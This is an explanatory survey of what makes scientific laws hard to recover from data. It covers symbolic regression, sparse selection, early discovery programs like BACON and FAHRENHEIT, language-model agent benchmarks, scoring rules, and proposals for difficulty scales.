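# What Makes a Scientific Law Hard to Discover from Data: Difficulty Scales for Evaluating Automated Discovery

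## What it means to recover a law from data, and what a difficulty scale is for

Automated law discovery, which researchers have worked on since the late 1970s, uses computer programs to find the equation behind a set of measurements. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from early programs that needed a human to supply a table of numbers to recent systems that run their own experiments. Some laws are much harder to recover from data than others. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) reports tests of PySR, a free program, on historical laws. PySR recovered Newton's law of gravitation in all five trials and Planck's law of thermal radiation in none. A difficulty scale would quantify that difference before anyone ran the program.

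### The task

Suppose an experimenter holds two masses fixed, varies the distance between them and records the force, in convenient units.

| Distance *d* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force *F* | 36 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 |

The formula F = 36/d² reproduces every column. It is the *law*, meaning the equation or system of equations that generates the data. The *solver* is whatever tries to find the law, such as a program, a language model or a person. The law's *structure* is its variables, terms and operators, written here as F = c/d², with an open constant c in place of the coefficient 36. The exponent 2 counts as structure here because changing it alters how the force falls off with d, while changing the coefficient alters only the force's strength.

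*Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the general case as y = φ(x, θ) + ε, where φ is the structure, θ the coefficients and ε random noise. In ordinary curve fitting, a person chooses φ and the computer estimates θ, whereas in *symbolic regression* the computer searches for both.

Programs usually store a formula as an *expression tree*. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a tree in which each leaf holds a variable or a number, and each inner node holds an operator that acts on the branches below it. The tree for 36/d² has five nodes: a division at the top, 36 and a power below the division, and d and 2 below the power.

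If the table is cut down to distances 1, 2 and 3, the formula F = 85 − 60d + 11d² fits all three columns exactly, just as 36/d² does. At distance 4, the longer formula predicts a force of 21, where the true value is 2.25. The shortened table gives no reason to prefer 36/d² except that it is shorter (five nodes instead of eleven), and most solvers rely on some such preference for short formulas.

### How the main kinds of solver work

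Evolutionary search looks for formulas through repeated mutation and selection. By default, PySR keeps forty populations of a thousand formulas each, which start out short and random. At each step it draws twelve formulas from a population, usually picks the best-scoring one, and changes a copy of it by altering a constant, swapping an operator, or adding or deleting a branch. The copy replaces the oldest formula in the population. Occasionally, two formulas exchange branches instead. After many such steps, the program simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants by standard numerical optimisation. Cranmer has it simplify only occasionally because a redundant expression can be one mutation away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but one mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y. PySR outputs a list of the most accurate formulas found at each size, normally measured in nodes,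 and a person or a fixed rule must then choose one.

Sparse selection builds a law by choosing a few terms from a list of candidates. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced SINDy, a method for laws that give the rate at which each quantity in a system changes. The user writes a library of candidate terms, such as all products of x, y and z up to fifth order. The computer fits the measured rates of change as a weighted sum of all the terms, sets every weight below a threshold to zero, refits the remaining terms, and repeats until the selection stops changing. On the Lorenz system, three short equations whose solutions are chaotic, SINDy picked out the seven correct terms from more than fifty candidates per equation and got their coefficients to within 0.03%. A threshold that is too high deletes true terms, and one that is too low keeps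 spurious ones, as Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*. The library matters more than the threshold, because SINDy cannot return a term that isn't in it. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) gives functions nested inside functions, such as sin(x + y²), as a case that is hard to cover with any library of reasonable size.

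Language-model agents propose formulas from what they learned in training and from the data in front of them, and most current tests also let them choose the data. NewtonBench (Zheng and colleagues) has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each built on a counterfactual law, which is a known law altered so that the agent can't solve the task by recall. In a gravitation task, the agent submits a list of masses and distances, a simulator returns the forces, and the agent can run more queries before submitting its law as a short Python function. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, in which the agent places test particles, receives noisy tracks over a fixed number of rounds, and submits both code and a written explanation. PySR and SINDy work on whatever table they are given, but these agents collect their own data and can choose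 it badly.

### Three ways to score an answer, and why they disagree

*Symbolic equivalence*, the strictest test of recovery, requires the submitted formula to be the true law, perhaps rearranged. Researchers apply this test differently. La Cava and colleagues accept a formula if it differs from the truth only by an added constant or a constant factor. Zheng and colleagues disregard the values of physical constants and use a language model to judge the match; its verdicts agreed with those of human experts in 98.3% of cases. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) and *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) follow the same practice. Cranmer checked every formula by eye after finding that automatic algebra often gave wrong verdicts. These choices change the score. If the law is 3·exp(−2d), the answer 3·exp(−1.9d) fails the rule of La Cava and colleagues, because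 the ratio of the two formulas varies with d, but passes a judge that ignores fitted constants. *Recovery rates*, the shares of tasks or attempts in which a solver finds the true law, are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same rule.

*Fit to held-out data* can be measured without knowing the true law. The tester sets aside part of the data (La Cava and colleagues set aside a quarter) and measures how well the formula predicts it. The usual measure is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)², where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that does no better than the mean scores 0. Zheng and colleagues instead measure error on a logarithmic scale, because physical quantities can span many orders of magnitude.

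*Prediction under new conditions* means testing in conditions where the solver had no data. Brunton and colleagues contrast Kepler's ellipses, which described the planets as he found them, with Newton's law, which also covers bodies that someone disturbs or launches. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses this kind of test, scoring forecasts for interventions that the agent has not seen.

A wrong law can fit data almost perfectly. In tests by La Cava and colleagues, the evolutionary program Operon gave the most accurate predictions on data with no known law. Where there was a known law, it rarely recovered it, despite near-perfect scores on held-out data. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example using Kepler's third law, by which the square of a planet's period grows as the cube of its distance from the Sun. The closest formula from any of the 25 programs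 tested was 1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, where a is the distance, with an R² of 1.00. Because tanh levels off, this formula gives nearly the same period for all planets very far from the Sun. The dataset has only six planets, so testing on a held-out quarter of it is unlikely to expose the error.

PySR was among those 25 programs, and Cranmer had earlier counted it as recovering Kepler's law in all five trials. Aldeia and colleagues used Cranmer's dataset but rescaled all variables before the search, which turns a bare power law into a longer formula with shifts inside it. This is probably one reason the results differed. The computing budgets were also different.

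A correct law can also predict the data imperfectly. With noisy measurements, the true law falls short of a perfect R², as Aldeia and colleagues note for Hubble's data on galaxies, and a formula that beats it is fitting the noise. In a chaotic system, even a nearly exact law fails at long-range prediction. The SINDy model of the Lorenz system has the right terms, but tiny errors in its coefficients make its trajectory diverge exponentially from the true one. When Zheng and colleagues raised the noise in the experiments of one model, GPT-5-mini, its symbolic accuracy kept falling while its prediction error stayed roughly level.

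The DiscoverPhysics results show a milder split among agents. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's, but it passed 36% of the worlds within five attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50%. A pass required both accurate prediction and a nearly complete explanation. The average explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, are too close to rank the two models on understanding, so the pass rates are better evidence.

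### What a difficulty scale must do

Forecasters want a difficulty scale because an average score depends on the mix of tasks in the benchmark. In NewtonBench, GPT-5 recovered about 90% of the easiest laws and 40% of the hardest, so changing the mix could produce almost any average in between. To predict results on research problems outside the benchmark, forecasters need to estimate how likely a system of known ability is to find a law of a given form from data of a given quality. Law discovery has no agreed equivalent of the scale used for software work, which measures a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, on that scale, that it completes half the time.

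To be useful in this way, a scale has to assign its number from properties of the task alone, before any solver runs. Many current orderings do not. Wiemann and colleagues rank their worlds from easy to hard by Claude Opus 4.7's scores, but other models would rank them differently. A world with a periodically reversing force was the hardest for most models, while the two strongest did well on it and scored lower than the rest on another. Aldeia and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark of more than 200 datasets for never categorising what made each one hard. When they chose a smaller set from it, though, they grouped datasets partly by how well existing programs had scored. That is a sensible way to get variety, but it cannot rate the difficulty of a problem that no program has tried.

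A difficulty score also has to predict success on laws that weren't used to build the scale. NewtonBench comes closer than most because its designers fixed the levels beforehand. An easy law is one or two alterations away from a textbook law, a medium law adds one or two more, and a hard law adds another one or two. Accuracy falls on average from level to level. But every area of physics contains the same mix of levels, and average accuracy still ranges from 18% for the Bose–Einstein distribution to 54% for the speed of sound, so the number of alterations doesn't explain this threefold spread. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that more alterations make a law both more complex and less like anything in the training data, so the count mixes these two properties.

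Finally, the scale has to hold for solvers that its builders did not use. In the simplest case, a stronger solver does better at every level and the order of the tasks stays the same. Cranmer's results partly support this. None of the six programs in that comparison found Planck's law or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the tasks. But PySR found Hubble's law, which is just a constant times distance, in all five of its trials, while the other five programs found it once in 25 trials combined. Ten of their misses were off by a constant and four produced no usable formula, so strict scoring and fragile software explain much of the gap. The order can also change with the data. La Cava and colleagues found that AI Feynman, a physics-inspired program, recovered 53% of one set of physics laws from clean data, nearly twice as many as its closest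 rival, but four other programs overtook it once the noise was high enough. A scale with one number per task can still work despite some reordering of this kind. If such reordering is common, each family of solvers would need its own scale.

### Three sources of failure

A solver can miss a law for three different reasons, and a property of the task makes recovery harder by increasing the chance of one or more of them.

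In a *data failure*, the data do not determine the law, as in the three-column table above. Brunton and colleagues found one in simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder. Once that flow settles into its regular rhythm, a third quantity z equals x² + y², so a quadratic term such as xz takes the same values as the cubic x(x² + y²). SINDy returned a cubic law when given only the settled flow, and more computing power would not have helped. It returned the correct quadratic law when given trajectories from before the flow settled. Agents that choose their experiments can cause data failures themselves, and Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures in their worlds to too little experimentation. One agent missed a force that varied over time because it had measured at too few moments.

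In a *search failure*, the data are sufficient to identify the law, but the solver never reaches it. SINDy is certain to fail this way when its library lacks a term in the law. PySR probably failed this way on Planck's law, since Cranmer checked every formula it returned and the law was not among them. Agents can also stop searching too early. When Zheng and colleagues gave models a tool for running code, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 51% to 41%. They suspect that stronger models use the tool to refine an early formula instead of looking for a better one, though their evidence is only correlational.

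In a *selection failure*, the solver finds the true law but ranks another formula above it. The usual cause is noise, because a slightly longer formula can fit the errors in the data and score better than the true law. Brunton and colleagues could match their cylinder data almost perfectly by allowing more terms, but the resulting formula included higher-order terms that do not belong in the law.

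When the true law is known, as in a benchmark, scoring it by the solver's own criterion shows whether search or selection failed. If the true law scores better than the formula the solver returned, the search fell short. If it scores worse, more searching would not have produced the right answer, and the problem is in the criterion or the data. Published recovery rates seldom come with this check. Even Cranmer's inspection of the full list leaves some doubt, because PySR keeps only the most accurate formula at each size and could have found the true law early, then replaced it with a wrong one of the same size.

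## What the early discovery programs could and could not find

From the late 1970s to 2009, each new generation of discovery programs recovered kinds of law that earlier ones had missed. The order in which they recovered them is the oldest evidence about what makes a law hard to find, although nobody planned it as an experiment. The sequence begins with BACON, a family of programs whose first version Pat Langley published in 1977.

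### BACON on Kepler's third law

BACON takes a table of measurements and adds columns to it. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) gives its three basic rules. If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. If a column is nearly constant, it proposes a law stating that the column is always constant. The program treats new columns the same as measured ones, so it can apply the rules to its own results.

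In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) work through the example of the planets, expressing each planet's distance *D* from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance and its period *P* in days.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* (× 1,000) | *D*²/*P* (× 1,000) | *D*³/*P*² (× 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 88.0 | 4.40 | 1.70 | 7.50 |
| Venus | 0.722 | 224.2 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 7.50 |
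| Earth | 1.000 | 365.3 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 7.50 |
| Mars | 1.525 | 687.6 | 2.22 | 3.38 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340.5 | 1.20 | 6.25 | 7.50 |
| Saturn | 9.543 | 10,765.3 | 0.89 | 8.46 | 7.50 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON computes *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies them to get a third new column, *D*³/*P*², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

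The method is quick because whether a column rises or falls determines the next step, but this also limits it to laws that can be reached by following those trends. BACON also checks whether plotting one column against another gives a straight line, so it can handle laws with an added constant, but it never constructs a sine or a logarithm.

Deciding whether a column is "nearly constant" requires a numerical tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on the data. *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed* (Schaffer, 1993) describes the test, which requires every value to lie within a set percentage of the column's mean. A tolerance of about 0.1% is enough to accept Kepler's law with modern figures for five planets, but Ohm's own measurements of electric current require 14.1%. When BACON's developers ran it on three sets of real data, they set the tolerance separately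 for each, always just high enough for the historical law to pass.

### Several variables, and properties nobody had measured

The three rules compare two columns at a time, so they cannot find a law with four quantities on their own. Later versions of BACON varied one quantity while holding the rest fixed, then treated the result as data. For a gas, the program first varies the pressure *p*, measures the volume *V*, and finds that *pV* is constant, at 2,496 for one mole at a temperature of 300. Repeating this at other temperatures gives a column of *pV* values, which are proportional to the temperature *T*. Varying the amount of gas *n* then gives *pV*/*nT* = 8.32, the ideal gas law. This method requires a measurement for every combination of settings, so five values for each of three quantities means 125 measurements.

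Success could also depend on which quantity the program varied first. Black's law gives the final temperature when two bodies of liquid mix. If BACON varies the starting temperatures first, it finds a series of straight lines and eventually the whole law. Langley and Zytkow show that if it varies a mass first, its rules find no regularity in the results. For example, adding a mass *M* of water at 40° to one unit at 20° gives a final temperature of 20(1 + 2*M*)/(1 + *M*). The law is the same in both cases, so a difficulty score based only on the formula would not capture the difference.

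Some laws involve quantities that are not in the table. BACON.4, from 1980, could introduce what its developers called *intrinsic properties*, numbers attached to named objects. In Simon and colleagues' example, a spring joins two blocks, and the ratio of their accelerations after release is constant for any given pair. Pairing block A with B, C, D and E gives ratios of 1.20, 0.80, 1.60 and 1.80. The program stores these as a property of B, C, D and E, which so far only relabels the data. When B then takes A's place, the ratios for C, D and E are 0.667, 1.33 and 1.50. Each is the stored value divided by 1.20, B's own number. The ratio for any pair is therefore one block's number divided by the other's, and the number is the block's mass.

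The law has empirical content because the second round of measurements could have contradicted it. It also replaces a separate constant for every pair of blocks with one number per block. The developers helped the program by telling it that a block keeps its identity when it changes places. The program also needed the hidden quantity to stay fixed. Later programs took up the harder problem of hidden variables that change during the experiment.

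### Laws that hold only in part of the range

BACON treated each law it found as valid for all values of the quantities it had varied, but many laws hold only for some values. For example, Black's law for mixing water with mercury fails once the water freezes or boils.

ABACUS, which Brian Falkenhainer and Ryszard Michalski published in 1986, sorted the rows of a table into groups that obeyed different laws. It then looked for conditions that separated the groups, such as a maximum or minimum value of some quantity. Conditions of this kind divide the data into boxes, so they describe a fixed melting point better than a limit that shifts as other quantities change.

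Zytkow's FAHRENHEIT, from 1987, could run more experiments to find the limits within which a law held, even when those limits shifted. After finding a law, it moved one quantity outward in steps that doubled until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the interval to locate the boundary. For 0.1 kg of water at 30° and 5 kg of mercury, it found that the law held for mercury temperatures between −18° and 142°. It then repeated the search at other water temperatures, treated the upper limit as another measured quantity, and found that this limit equaled 160 minus 0.6 times the water temperature.

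FAHRENHEIT also dealt with the problem of order. When it found no law for a quantity, it moved that quantity to the back of the queue and tried the next. Langley and Zytkow put the worst case at *N*(*N* + 1)/2 attempts for *N* quantities, or 21 for six. A version that could also reopen earlier choices was more thorough, but its worst case was *N*! attempts, or 720 for six.

### Laws of change and motion

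BACON and FAHRENHEIT recorded only the final temperature of a mixture, not how it got there. They also needed an experimenter who could hold all other variables constant. Kramer and colleagues call this a strong assumption because experimenters often can't do so. For example, nobody can hold a lake or a planet's neighbours constant.

LAGRANGE, which Sašo Džeroski and Ljupčo Todorovski published in 1993, removed both restrictions. It takes a record of a system over time and computes rates of change up to a chosen order. It then multiplies the quantities together in every combination up to a chosen size and uses linear regression to fit an equation with these products as terms. From counts of prey *x* and predators *y*, for example, it could form the product *xy* and return d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*. SINDy later used the same design, with a step that discards unneeded terms.

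The number of products grows quickly. A cart balancing two poles has a position and two angles, which make nine quantities with their first and second derivatives. These give 219 products of up to three factors, not counting those with sines and cosines of the angles. LAGRANGE could not solve this problem, but its successor LAGRAMGE (1997) could. Kramer and colleagues credit the difference to a *grammar*, a set of rules for which expressions the program may build. An ecologist could require, for instance, that two terms always appear together. LAGRAMGE later modeled real plankton populations. The number of candidate equations had probably blocked LAGRANGE. LAGRAMGE reduced that number by using what people already knew about the system, so its success is weak evidence about how hard the equations are to find from data alone.

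Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson's 2009 program looked for conserved quantities, such as energy, in recordings of moving objects. This was hard because the data had no output column for a formula to match. A law for force or for a rate of change has such a column, but nobody measures a pendulum's energy directly. A program can instead look for any formula that stays constant, as BACON did, but a search over free-form formulas will turn up ones such as sin²*x* + cos²*x*, which is constant whatever the data.

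Schmidt and Lipson solved this problem by testing a prediction from each candidate. Take a weight on a spring, with position *x* and velocity *v*. If *f*(*x*, *v*) stays constant during the motion, then d*v*/d*x* = −(∂*f*/∂*x*)/(∂*f*/∂*v*). The candidate *v*² + 4*x*² therefore predicts a slope of −4*x*/*v*, which the program can compare with the recording. For sin²*x* + cos²*x*, both derivatives are zero, so it predicts no slope and gets no credit. With this test and an evolutionary search like PySR's, the program recovered energy laws for systems ranging from carts on an air track to a chaotic double pendulum. Reusing pieces of the laws it had found for simple systems sped up the search on complex ones.

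### How much the researchers supplied

Whoever prepares a planetary table with two columns has already chosen the quantities that matter. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1989) tested how hard it is for people to find the law relating them. They gave fourteen volunteers Kepler's data without saying where it came from or what the columns meant, and recorded them as they looked for a law. Four found it and a fifth came very close. The volunteers' methods resembled BACON's, and they spent most of their effort trying one kind of function after another.

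Four out of fourteen is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 8% to 58%. Still, it suggests that fitting the formula was not the main difficulty for Kepler, who had spent seventeen years on the underlying observations. The comparison is rough, because Kepler was also working on much else and could not be sure that a law existed.

The standard objection to BACON is that its developers had done the hard part. Heeffer makes this objection in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, using the law of refraction. BACON.4 received the sines of the angles instead of the angles, so it only had to find a constant ratio between two columns. The historical data would also have misled it. For centuries the standard source was Ptolemy's table, in which the angle in water goes up by 7.5°, then 7°, then 6.5° and so on. Heeffer attributes this pattern to an ancient habit of smoothing numbers into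 regular sequences. A quadratic formula fits the table exactly, so a program able to fit quadratics would have returned that formula and missed the sine law.

BACON.1 received made-up planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer points out that *P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 3/5 fits these three points just as well, and concludes that the developers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law. This criticism is partly fair, because rules that build only products and ratios favour power laws. But the quadratic no longer fits exactly when the data come from six real planets.

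Simon and colleagues had anticipated the general charge, conceding that until such a program discovered something new, critics could say that its programmers had implicitly given it the knowledge. They knew of no formal way to settle the matter, so they could only inspect the program for assumptions tailored to particular laws. They judged BACON reasonably free of these, since the same four general heuristics had recovered laws across physics and chemistry. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) also narrowed the claim, noting that finding a law in data is one scientific task among many and can start only once someone has suitable data. He recalled coming across such data only once in his career.

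Inspecting the rules can't show how often they work on data their designers did not choose, so Schaffer rebuilt the basic BACON program and ran it on 100 cases from early twentieth-century issues of the *Physical Review*. In each case, a physicist had published a table of two quantities and proposed a formula. With a tolerance of 30%, the program proposed the physicist's formula in 33 cases and a different one in 31. Tightening the tolerance to 3.75% cut these to 13 and 10, so requiring a closer fit made the answers only slightly more reliable.

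The programs' failures were mostly in selecting a formula rather than searching for one, even for the simplest class of law. Four simple forms covered 70% of the physicists' formulas, and a program that only checked six fixed combinations, such as *y*/*x* and *xy*, did about as well as a restricted version of BACON. Schaffer's best program instead tested whether the leading formula fitted clearly better than its closest rivals. It matched the physicist in 31.5 cases (some cases held several tables and counted fractionally) and gave a different answer in only 10. The physicist's formula may not be the true law, but matching it is a much better test than rediscovering a handful of famous examples.

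Schaffer's survey of the journal also casts doubt on the later versions of BACON, which needed data from experiments that varied one quantity at a time. Physicists very rarely published such data.

### The ranking, and why it is confounded

| Program | What it added | What had blocked earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| BACON.1 (1977) | Power laws in two quantities | |
| BACON.3 and BACON.4 (1979–80) | Laws in several quantities; fixed hidden properties | Rules that compared only two measured columns |
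| ABACUS and FAHRENHEIT (1986–87) | Laws with limits | The assumption that a law holds everywhere |
| LAGRANGE (1993) | Differential equations from uncontrolled records | No rates of change; the need to hold other quantities fixed |
| LAGRAMGE (1997) | Larger systems, such as two poles on a cart | Too many candidate equations |
| Schmidt and Lipson (2009) | Conserved quantities | No output column to match |

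How hard a law was to find depended on what the programmer had built in, and one earlier program does not fit the table's order from easy to hard. In 1974, three years before BACON, Donald Gerwin built a system that looked for formulas such as *x*² sin *x* + ln *x* in ten noisy data points. Langley and Zytkow report that it recovered many of them, whereas BACON could not express that formula. Gerwin's program could handle such formulas because it had separate rules for recognising the pattern that each kind of function leaves in the data.

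Computers also became far faster between 1977 and 2009. BACON needed three new columns to find Kepler's law, whereas an evolutionary search has to score enormous numbers of formulas, which would have been impractical on 1970s computers. The dates of these methods therefore depend partly on when computers became fast enough to run them.

The examples also changed, and the developers chose them. Schaffer found that the whole literature up to the early 1990s drew on only six or seven cases of real scientific practice. Each date in the table marks the first demonstrated success on a suitable example. It doesn't indicate the recovery rate or whether anyone had tried that kind of law before.

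The comparison between BACON and FAHRENHEIT is the most reliable, because FAHRENHEIT contained a routine very similar to BACON.4 and came only a few years later. FAHRENHEIT overcame two obstacles that don't appear in a law's formula, limits on the law's range and an unlucky order of experiments. Of the obstacles in the table, these are therefore the least likely to have been overcome through faster computers or a different method of fitting formulas.

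## Functional form: how the size and shape of a formula affect recovery

BACON missed some laws because it could not express them. Most later solvers can express almost any formula, but there are far more formulas than they could ever try.

### Counting the candidates

Take formulas built only from operators that join two branches, such as + and ×. A tree with *n* of these operators has *n* + 1 leaves. The number of possible shapes is the *n*th Catalan number, (2*n*)!/(*n*!(*n* + 1)!), which runs 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, 132 as *n* goes from 1 to 6. If the solver has *b* operators for the inner nodes and *l* symbols for the leaves, the number of trees is

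Catalan(*n*) · *bⁿ* · *l*ⁿ⁺¹.

With the four arithmetic operators and three leaf symbols, there are 5 × 64 × 81 = 25,920 trees with three operators, and 132 × 4,096 × 2,187, or about 1.18 billion, with six. A computer that tested a million trees a second would finish the six-operator trees in about twenty minutes and the ten-operator trees in about 99 years.

Adding variables also increases the number of candidate formulas. Going from three leaf symbols to six multiplies the number with six operators by 2⁷ = 128, whether or not the law uses the extra columns.

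The count is higher than the number of different formulas, because *x* + *y* and *y* + *x* are separate trees, and some formulas are counted more often than others. There are 864 trees with two operators and leaves chosen from *x*, *y* and *z*. Twelve of them equal *x* + *y* + *z*, since the order and grouping don't matter, but only two equal *x*/(*y* + *z*). A solver that guessed at random would hit the sum six times as often as the quotient, although both trees have five nodes. Size is therefore only part of what makes a formula hard to find, even for a solver that guesses at random.

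### What the hardness proofs establish

Clever search can avoid most of these candidates, but probably not in every case. In 2022 Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved that symbolic regression is *NP-hard*. This means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a huge class of other problems, including some in scheduling and logic, for which no fast general method is known.

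In a simple special case of formula recovery, a table has one row, with the values 6, 10 and 15 in its input columns and 29 in its output column, and the solver may only add columns together, with repeats allowed. No such sum equals 29, although 28, 30 and 31 are all reachable. With many columns and large numbers, deciding whether any sum matches the output is a version of the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

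Toby Cubitt, Jens Eisert and Michael Wolf proved a related result for laws of change in their 2012 paper, *Extracting Dynamical Equations from Experimental Data is NP Hard*. The result holds however precise and plentiful the data are. The data are snapshots of a system at separate times. Someone who photographs a spinning wheel once a second can't tell how many full turns it made between photographs. Similarly, a system with many modes of motion has a separate unknown count for each mode. The solver has to find counts that together give a permissible law, for example one in which no rate of transition between states is negative. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modes.

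Neither proof helps to rank laws by difficulty. NP-hardness describes how the effort needed for the worst cases grows with problem size, not how hard a single case is. Ohm's law and Planck's law, for example, are instances of the same NP-hard problem. The worst cases may also look nothing like physics. In the subset-sum example, the answer depends on arithmetical coincidences within one row of data, whereas a physicist would infer a law from many rows. The proofs do justify doubt that any solver will find every law quickly.

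### How recovery falls with size

Measured recovery drops as formulas grow. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, sorted 144 known formulas by their number of operators. They focused on pre-trained solvers, which are neural networks that learn from a vast collection of random formulas with matching data and can then propose a formula directly for a new table of data. The best two of these, NeSymReS and TPSR, recovered nearly 80% of formulas with up to four operators, about 40% of those with five to eight, and almost none of the longer ones.

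Part of that decline may come from the number of variables. NeSymReS was trained only on formulas with up to three variables, and longer formulas tend to have more. But TPSR uses a network trained on formulas with up to ten, and its rate fell just as steeply, so this can't be the whole explanation. The figures also come from favourable data, with inputs from the range each network was trained on. Outside that range, NeSymReS's overall rate fell from 31% to 4%, while the rate for PySR, which has no such training, fell from 45% to 40%.

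*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) reports that all known symbolic regression algorithms recover formulas less often as the formulas become more complex. The benchmark tests how well solvers recover secret formulas while varying the number of variables, the sample size and the range of the data. This should make it easier to separate the effect of formula size from the effects of these factors.

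The pattern is less regular when formulas are divided into finer groups. In *Beyond Error-Based Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ten solvers on 42 formulas, twelve times each, with the same search budget and no noise. Three of the best were PySR, DSR (which trains a neural network from scratch on each dataset) and their own program, EGRL-SR.

| Length of formula | Number of formulas | EGRL-SR | DSR | PySR |
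|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 4 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 9–10 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 11–12 | 4 | 100% | 77% | 46% |
| 13–14 | 6 | 100% | 61% | 47% |
| 15–16 | 10 | 88% | 29% | 30% |
| 17–20 | 4 | 56% | 11% | 48% |
| 21–30 | 5 | 58% | 23% | 0% |
| 31 or more | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Length predicts recovery well at the extremes, where every solver in the table found nearly all the shortest formulas and none of the longest. In between, PySR did better at lengths 17–20 than at 15–16, but the longer group had only four formulas, so this could easily be chance.

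For formulas of length 13–14, DSR's recovery rate averaged 61%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points between formulas, which is close to the largest possible for that average. DSR must have found most of these formulas either almost every time or almost never. Knowing that a formula is this long therefore does little to help predict whether DSR will find it.

### The number of variables

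*Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment* (Otte, Franke and Hutter, 2026) splits 116 formulas, mostly from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, by number of variables. A solver passes if its formula reaches an R² above 0.999 on held-out data, which measures fit rather than symbolic recovery.

| Solver | Up to five variables (102 problems) | Six or more (14 problems) |
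|---|---|---|
| RASR | 86.7% | 22.1% |
| Flash-ANSR | 92.2% | 70.0% |
| Operon | 90.4% | 47.1% |

All three solvers did worse with more variables, but the drop ranged from 22 to 65 percentage points. RASR, Otte and colleagues' solver, had the largest drop even though its training included formulas with up to eleven variables. Flash-ANSR had two advantages unrelated to the formulas: its training data resembled the Feynman data, and it sampled sixteen times as many candidates per problem.

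Of RASR's failed runs on the Feynman problems, 70% still had an R² above 0.99, so a slightly looser threshold would have shrunk the gap.

A formula's minimum size also grows with its number of variables. A formula with six variables needs at least six leaves and five binary operators to join them. Comparing problems by variable count alone therefore can't separate the effect of variable count from that of size, and fourteen problems are too few to correct for size.

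### SRSD's easy, medium and hard sets

*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) uses formula size as an explicit scale of difficulty. Its collection, SRSD, has 120 formulas, again mostly from the Feynman lectures. The original Feynman datasets drew most quantities, including the speed of light, from the range 1 to 5. SRSD gives physical constants their real values and draws variables from ranges that an experiment might cover.

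Matsubara and colleagues sorted the problems into 30 easy, 40 medium and 50 hard ones, using the number of operations in the true formula and a quantity meant to capture how widely the inputs range. That quantity is |log₁₀(max − min)|, where the maximum and minimum are taken over all the sampled ranges in the problem.

The second measure mostly reflects how large or small the input values are, not how widely they range. In SRSD's friction problem, *F* = *μN*, both inputs run from 0.01 to 1, which gives a score of almost exactly 0. In its capacitor problem, *V* = *q*/*C*, both run from 0.00001 to 0.001, which gives a score of 3, even though the inputs again span a factor of 100. Stating the charge in millicoulombs and the capacitance in millifarads would bring that score down to 0 as well, without changing the physics. The choice of units can still matter, because very small numbers can cause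 trouble for a solver.

Even so, the sets predict recovery in the right order. PySR recovered 60% of the easy laws, 30% of the medium and 4% of the hard. DSR recovered 47%, 10% and 2%, and none of the eight programs tested did better on a harder set than on an easier one. SRSD also rates each problem without using any solver's results, as a difficulty scale must. But because it has only three levels and combines two properties, it can't show how much each contributes to difficulty.

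### When the scoring makes laws look harder

Some of the apparent difficulty of long formulas comes from how answers are scored. A long formula can usually be rearranged in more ways than a short one, and an automatic checker may not recognise every version as correct. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023), an analysis of a 2022 competition, found that slightly imprecise constants can stop a formula from simplifying, and that the algebra software can fail to simplify a correct formula.

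*Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (Martinek, 2025) gives examples from SRSD in which the usual check fails. A solver may return the denominator *v*₄² − *v*₅² as (*v*₄ − *v*₅)(*v*₄ + *v*₅), or write the bell curve exp(−*v*²/2) as 0.60653 raised to the power *v*². A scientist would accept either version and rearrange it.

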